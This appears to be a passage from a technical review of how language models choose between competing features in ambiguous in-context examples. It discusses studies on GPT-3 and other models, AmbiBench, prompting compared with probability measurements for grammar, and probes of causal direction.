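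Exposure to the test might explain the improvement on HANS, since the dataset and the code that generates it have been public since 2019. Madaan and colleagues searched a large pretraining corpus for eight-token sequences from HANS and found almost none. However, they used this corpus to train two models of their own, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, so the search doesn't rule out exposure in the released models.

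A search for exact matches would also miss similar pairs and explanations of why the heuristics fail, either of which could improve a large model's score on HANS. BERT reached 100% on HANS after training on pairs from the same templates, although none of those pairs appeared in the test. The gains from examples in the prompt raise a similar problem if those examples come from HANS's own data, because some of them will contradict the heuristics.

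HANS was designed to test what a model learns from MNLI, where overlap usually gives the right label. Even a perfect score from a prompted model wouldn't show this, because the model could answer correctly from the English it already knows, regardless of what it would learn from MNLI. To test which feature current models prefer, researchers would have to fine-tune an open one on MNLI many times, test it on constructions that are in neither HANS nor MNLI, and report results for the two labels separately.

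## Ambiguous examples given in a prompt

Larger language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. The model is given a few labelled examples followed by an unlabelled one, and it continues the text with a label. The examples influence the answer only through the activations they produce. Researchers can therefore test feature preference without fine-tuning, by giving the model ambiguous examples followed by a disambiguating one. The result can't depend on learning rates or the starting values of a new layer, but it can depend on the wording of the prompt.

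### Sixteen examples that fit two rules

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, ran this test on GPT-3, OpenAI's next-word predictor with 175 billion parameters. In one prompt, eight positive film reviews have the label 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews have the label 0, so the labels could depend on sentiment or on topic. The prompt ends with a new review, such as a positive one of a restaurant, and the word "Label:". The model's answer is

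*f*(*x*) = the label *y* with the highest *p*(*y* | sixteen examples, *x*).

The researchers shuffled the examples and corrected for any general tendency to favour one label, since both are known to affect in-context learning. They tested four tasks, each with a standard feature that the dataset was built to measure and several competitors:

| Task | Standard feature | Competing features |
|---|---|---|
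| Reviews | Positive or negative | Film or restaurant, length, final punctuation mark, presence of "food" or "nice", words in capitals |
| Online comments | Toxic or not | Gender, sexuality, religion or race mentioned, length, words in capitals |
| Sentence pairs from MNLI | Entailed or not | Genre of the source, word overlap, relative length, negation in the hypothesis |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | Yes or no | Question word, word overlap, form of the question, length of the passage |

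For each pair of features, they calculated how often the model's labels agreed with each feature on 1,200 disambiguating examples, averaged over three random prompts. The two percentages add up to 100, and 50% means no preference on average. The experiment compares meaning with surface cues and other properties of content. Unlike MSGS, it has no syntactic features in its standard set.

### What the two versions of GPT-3 followed

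Si and colleagues compared the original model, davinci, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. The table shows the percentage of each model's labels that agreed with the standard feature. In the "half disambiguating" columns, eight of the sixteen examples in the prompt contradict the competing feature, so it predicts their labels no better than chance.

| Task | davinci, all ambiguous | davinci, half disambiguating | text-davinci-002, all ambiguous | text-davinci-002, half disambiguating |
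|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 89.3 | Not tested | 97.3 | Not tested |
| Toxicity | 45.8 | 51.1 | 45.9 | 57.5 |
| Entailment | 31.9 | 53.2 | 66.1 | 77.5 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 38.2 | 54.1 | 73.4 | 76.5 |

Both models strongly favoured sentiment, and neither showed a clear preference on toxicity. On the other two tasks, davinci leaned towards the competing features and text-davinci-002 towards the standard ones. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction training may have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks. If so, its answers may reflect familiarity with the entailment task more than a general preference for meaning.

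The averages again hide large differences between features. On reviews, davinci followed sentiment at least 92% of the time against every competing feature except topic, against which it did so only 56.1% of the time. On sentence pairs, it followed genre (government documents against fiction or telephone conversations) 88.5% of the time and word overlap 69.5%, but it had little preference between entailment and length. Two of the five competitors in the sentence-pair average involve genre. Without them, davinci followed the competing feature only 54.6% of the time, which only weakly supports the researchers' claim that it generally prefers shallow lexical features.

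Another problem is that davinci's results on entailment may not reflect a preference. When half the examples contradicted the competing feature, davinci agreed with entailment only 53.2% of the time, barely above chance, so it may have been unable to learn entailment from sixteen examples. Warstadt and colleagues used control tasks to exclude such cases, but Si and colleagues had none. The same doubt applies to the scores near 50% on toxicity.

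### Instructions, explanations and label words

A user who wants the model to follow one particular feature can change the prompt. Si and colleagues tried four remedies, one at a time:

- They replaced "1" and "0" with words that describe the intended feature, such as "positive" and "negative".
- They put an instruction at the start that described the intended feature.
- They added an explanation to each example, such as a statement that the review ends with an exclamation mark and the answer is therefore 1.
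- They replaced half the examples with disambiguating ones.

The table gives the average change in agreement with the intended feature, in percentage points. The columns for the standard feature leave out sentiment, which both models already followed.

| Remedy | Towards the standard feature, davinci | Towards the standard feature, text-davinci-002 | Towards a competing feature, davinci | Towards a competing feature, text-davinci-002 |
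|---|---|---|---|---|
| New label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Disambiguating examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Instructions didn't help davinci but worked well for text-davinci-002, which was trained to follow them. Surprisingly, describing a competing feature to text-davinci-002 often worked better than giving it examples that ruled out the standard one. Si and colleagues take this to suggest that in-context learning may work partly by recognizing a task the model can already do, rather than by learning the relation between inputs and labels from the examples. New label words would then help because they name the task. On the yes-or-no questions, for instance, davinci agreed with the correct answer 38.2% of the time when the labels were "1" and "0", but 68.8% when they were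 "yes" and "no", so it could answer many of the questions but hadn't connected the answers with the numbers.

Strong preferences were hard to reverse. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 followed two features that competed with sentiment, in percent:

| Prompt | Film or restaurant | Final punctuation mark |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous examples only | 7.6 | 0.9 |
| New label words | 99.5 | 3.4 |
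| Instruction | 98.9 | About 15 |
| Explanations | 73.6 | 49.5 |
| Disambiguating examples | 99.3 | 2.0 |

Even when half the examples in the prompt contradicted sentiment, the model almost never followed the punctuation. In MSGS, making 1% of the training set disambiguating changed most models' preferences, but that was 100 sentences, and this prompt had only eight disambiguating reviews.

Lovering and colleagues would ask whether punctuation is harder to extract than topic. Their measure of extractability requires training the model, and Si and colleagues note that the idea doesn't transfer easily to in-context learning. One possible substitute is an online code that uses a prompt with unambiguous examples of a single feature in place of training data. A researcher could then calculate the ratio of the code lengths for two features without changing the model's parameters.

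### How people resolve the same ambiguity

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave people and models the same prompts. Their benchmark, AmbiBench, pairs six features: whether the subject is a human or an animal, and whether the location is indoors or outdoors; whether a leader is religious or secular, and whether the pronoun is "he" or "she"; and whether the sentence contains a proper noun, and whether it contains a negation. A program generated the sentences from templates.

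In one experiment, each prompt had two labelled sentences and a third to classify. For example, "The hawk is in the canyon" might have the label X and "The director is in the museum" the label Y. The labels could depend on whether the subject is human or on whether the location is outdoors. The test sentence "The hiker is in the meadow" distinguishes these two rules because it has a human subject and an outdoor location. Some prompts named the relevant feature, and others replaced its name with "[category withheld]".

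When the prompt named the feature, people made no errors on five of the six features, and the two largest instruction-trained models came close. The original davinci and the smaller models did poorly. When the prompt didn't name the feature, accuracy was usually around 50% at best, as expected if neither people nor models had a consistent preference. But people always answered correctly when the feature was negation, which Tamkin and colleagues suggest may reflect a human bias that the models lack. Only 51 people took this version, one prompt each, so about eight or nine saw each feature. If everyone had guessed, the chance of a perfect score on at least one feature would have been about 1% or 2%, so the result is probably not due to chance, but it should be confirmed with a larger sample.

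Another experiment measured how quickly people and models use evidence. The two features varied independently over 20 examples, so after the first one, each new example had an even chance of ruling out one of the two rules. After six examples, the probability that both rules still fit was 1/32, so an ideal learner would make almost no errors from then on. Every model fell well short of this, but text-davinci-002 did better than the 96 human participants. Model size alone didn't explain the results, since the original davinci did worse than the smaller curie (6.7 billion parameters). Training on human feedback made davinci much better but curie worse.

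This second experiment is weak evidence about preference, because the examples soon rule out one feature, and a model with a strong initial preference could still do well by abandoning it quickly. In a small practical test, Tamkin and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 to write commands that create online storage for named people. Both examples in the prompt had Japanese names and used a server region in Japan. For a new person with a non-Japanese name, the model sometimes chose another region, and did so far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. After one more example, in which a name of the same national origin as the new person's was also paired with the Japanese region, the model's answers were nearly perfect.

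### Training models to use ambiguous prompts

A model's earlier training affects how it learns from a prompt. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned davinci on 272 AmbiBench prompts that involved four of the features, then tested it on the other two. The fine-tuned model matched text-davinci-002 and seemed to do better over the first eight examples. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied made no difference. The model therefore needed practice at choosing between two possible rules, not just practice with the format.

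*In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues, 2024) studied the same issue in transformers trained from scratch to classify images in context. These aren't pretrained language models, but their training data are fully known. Each input was a list of bird photographs labelled as land birds or water birds. A separate pretrained network converted the photographs to vectors. The background agreed with the label in 90% of the examples. A transformer trained in the usual way did about as well with two labelled examples as with 512, because the task never changed and the model had stored the solution in its parameters. To prevent this, the researchers randomly reordered the vectors' dimensions in each training sequence, so the model had to learn the task from the examples.

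They also trained a version on sequences in which the labelled examples kept the correlation but the photographs to be classified did not. At first this brought little further benefit, because a linear probe could read the background from the vectors with only about 65% accuracy, compared with 95% for the type of bird. The researchers then added a large constant vector that marked the background, which raised the probe's accuracy to 100%. With this change, the version trained on uncorrelated queries did much better than the version trained without them. This fits the earlier finding that networks rely more on cues that are more available. The improvement did not carry over to new tasks with misleading cues until the researchers trained on many different synthetic tasks.

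### Asking a model about grammar

A wrong answer can mean that the model followed the other feature, couldn't detect the intended one, or had the information but failed to express it. After 20 AmbiBench examples, Tamkin and colleagues asked the two best models to name the withheld category. The models sometimes succeeded with religious leaders and proper nouns but mostly failed with the other categories, even though they classified the sentences well.

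Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, examined this problem for syntax. They tested six models (three sizes of Flan-T5, with up to 3 billion parameters, and three versions of GPT-3) on 735 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Their direct method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the two sentences. They also prompted the models to judge whether a single sentence was good English or to choose the better of two sentences.

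The direct method nearly always gave the highest accuracy. Models that scored above chance did better when they were given both sentences than when they judged one at a time. The experiments also covered word prediction and plausibility. Across all of them, the models' answers agreed less with the direct measurements as the question became less like ordinary word prediction. A model that fails when asked about grammar may still distinguish the sentences by the probabilities it assigns them.

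Part of the gap for single sentences comes from the scoring. The direct method only ranks two sentences, but a yes-or-no answer also needs a threshold. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 after every grammatical sentence and 0.7 after every ungrammatical one, it ranks every pair correctly but always answers "yes", so it scores 50%. Showing both sentences removes this problem, so that comparison is better evidence that the question itself causes difficulty. Worked examples might have helped, but Hu and Levy's prompts included none.

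They propose that a model's probabilities correspond to its linguistic competence and its answers to its performance, a distinction that linguists usually apply to people. They also cite the linguist Roni Katzir, who rejects the distinction for language models because more time or resources wouldn't help a model correct its errors. The dispute matters less for feature preference, which concerns behaviour. But a study that asks a model questions to establish whether it *represents* a syntactic feature can underestimate the model.

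### Causal direction in the activations and in the answer

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, made a similar comparison using a linear probe instead of word probabilities. They tested nine instruction-trained models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and DeepSeek families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models short stories that contradict common sense, for instance by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer, followed by a yes-or-no question about cause and effect. They trained the probe on the activations at the end of prompts that agreed with common sense, then applied it to 80 prompts that did not.

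The probe identified the causal direction with at least 96.9% accuracy in every model, while the models' own answers were right between 35.0% and 52.5% of the time. The gap ranged from 47 to 62 percentage points and didn't close as the models grew. These are five of the nine, in percent:

| Model | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of yes/no answers | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 99.4 | 47.5 | 100 |
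| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.4 | 50.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 99.4 | 48.7 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100 | 50.0 | 92.5 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 97.5 | 47.5 | 100 |

Ding and Zhang say that the answers revert to common sense, but the last column suggests otherwise. The correct answer always contradicts common sense in these stories, so a model that always followed common sense would score 0%, not 50%. Two of the models answered "yes" to every question, which is correct for 47.5% of them.

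Several controls support the probe. Its accuracy was 30 to 36 points higher than that of probes trained on random labels, and it stayed above 91% at layers chosen in advance. The gap between the probe's accuracy and that of the model's answers also appeared in a version of Qwen2.5 7B without instruction training. But Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the direction label is partly confounded with the format of the question, a problem that the comparison with random labels can't detect. A probe trained on one phrasing averaged only 67% on others. They therefore built six cleaner sets of 24 questions each, which separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlation. On these, the probe was always right for Qwen2.5 14B, but so were the model's yes/no answers. These results support the claim that the model represents causal direction, but they don't reproduce the gap.

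Changing the form of the answer gives stronger evidence that the models can use the information. With the same story, Qwen2.5 7B scored 26.3% when asked whether one thing caused the other, but 98.8% when it had to choose between two arrows labelled A and B. The two questions aren't quite equivalent, since the arrow question presupposes a causal link.

The interventions were less conclusive. Pushing the activations along the causal direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points. When the researchers replaced the whole activation vector at a late layer with one from a matching common-sense story, 57.1% of 42 wrong answers became right. A vector from so late in the network may already contain the other story's answer, so the result doesn't show that the model used causal direction to reach its answer.

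Causal direction is a matter of meaning, and a model could express it badly but have no such difficulty with syntax. The result is at most an analogy for feature preference. Hu and Levy's experiment is more relevant because it tests grammar.

### Three causes of a wrong answer

Once a researcher has checked that a model can detect the intended feature, a wrong answer may still have any of these causes:

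| Cause | Expected pattern of answers | Change that should help |
|---|---|---|
| The model prefers another feature | Labels consistently follow that feature | Disambiguating examples |
| The answer is a poor readout of what the model represents | Answers are close to chance or favour one word, while probabilities or another format give the right result | A different form of answer |
| The model misunderstood the request | Answers would be correct for a different question | A clearer instruction |

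The behavior of text-davinci-002 fits the first row, since 99% of its labels followed sentiment rather than punctuation. A model that always answers "yes" fits the second. A model that consistently answered questions about an invented world with facts about the real one would fit the third. However, both rules are acceptable when the examples are purely ambiguous, so a model can misunderstand the request only if the prompt also specifies which feature the user wants.

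The remedies don't fully separate the causes. Label words such as "yes" and "no" clarify the task and also give the model a more natural way to answer, so either effect could explain the improvement in davinci's answers to yes-or-no questions. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to check first whether the model can use the intended feature in an unambiguous prompt, then vary the instruction and the form of the answer independently.

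These distinctions apply to any model, but the measured preferences are specific to the models tested. Si and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3 in January 2023, and even those two differed in their preferences on entailment. Tamkin and colleagues used models of the same generation, and the models in Ding and Zhang's 2026 study date from 2024 or earlier, so we can't infer from these results which features the leading models of 2026 follow. Repeating the GPT-3 experiment on a current model would require little more than the labels it outputs, whereas Hu and Levy's method requires word probabilities. OpenAI removed access to arbitrary word probabilities for one of its models two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted.
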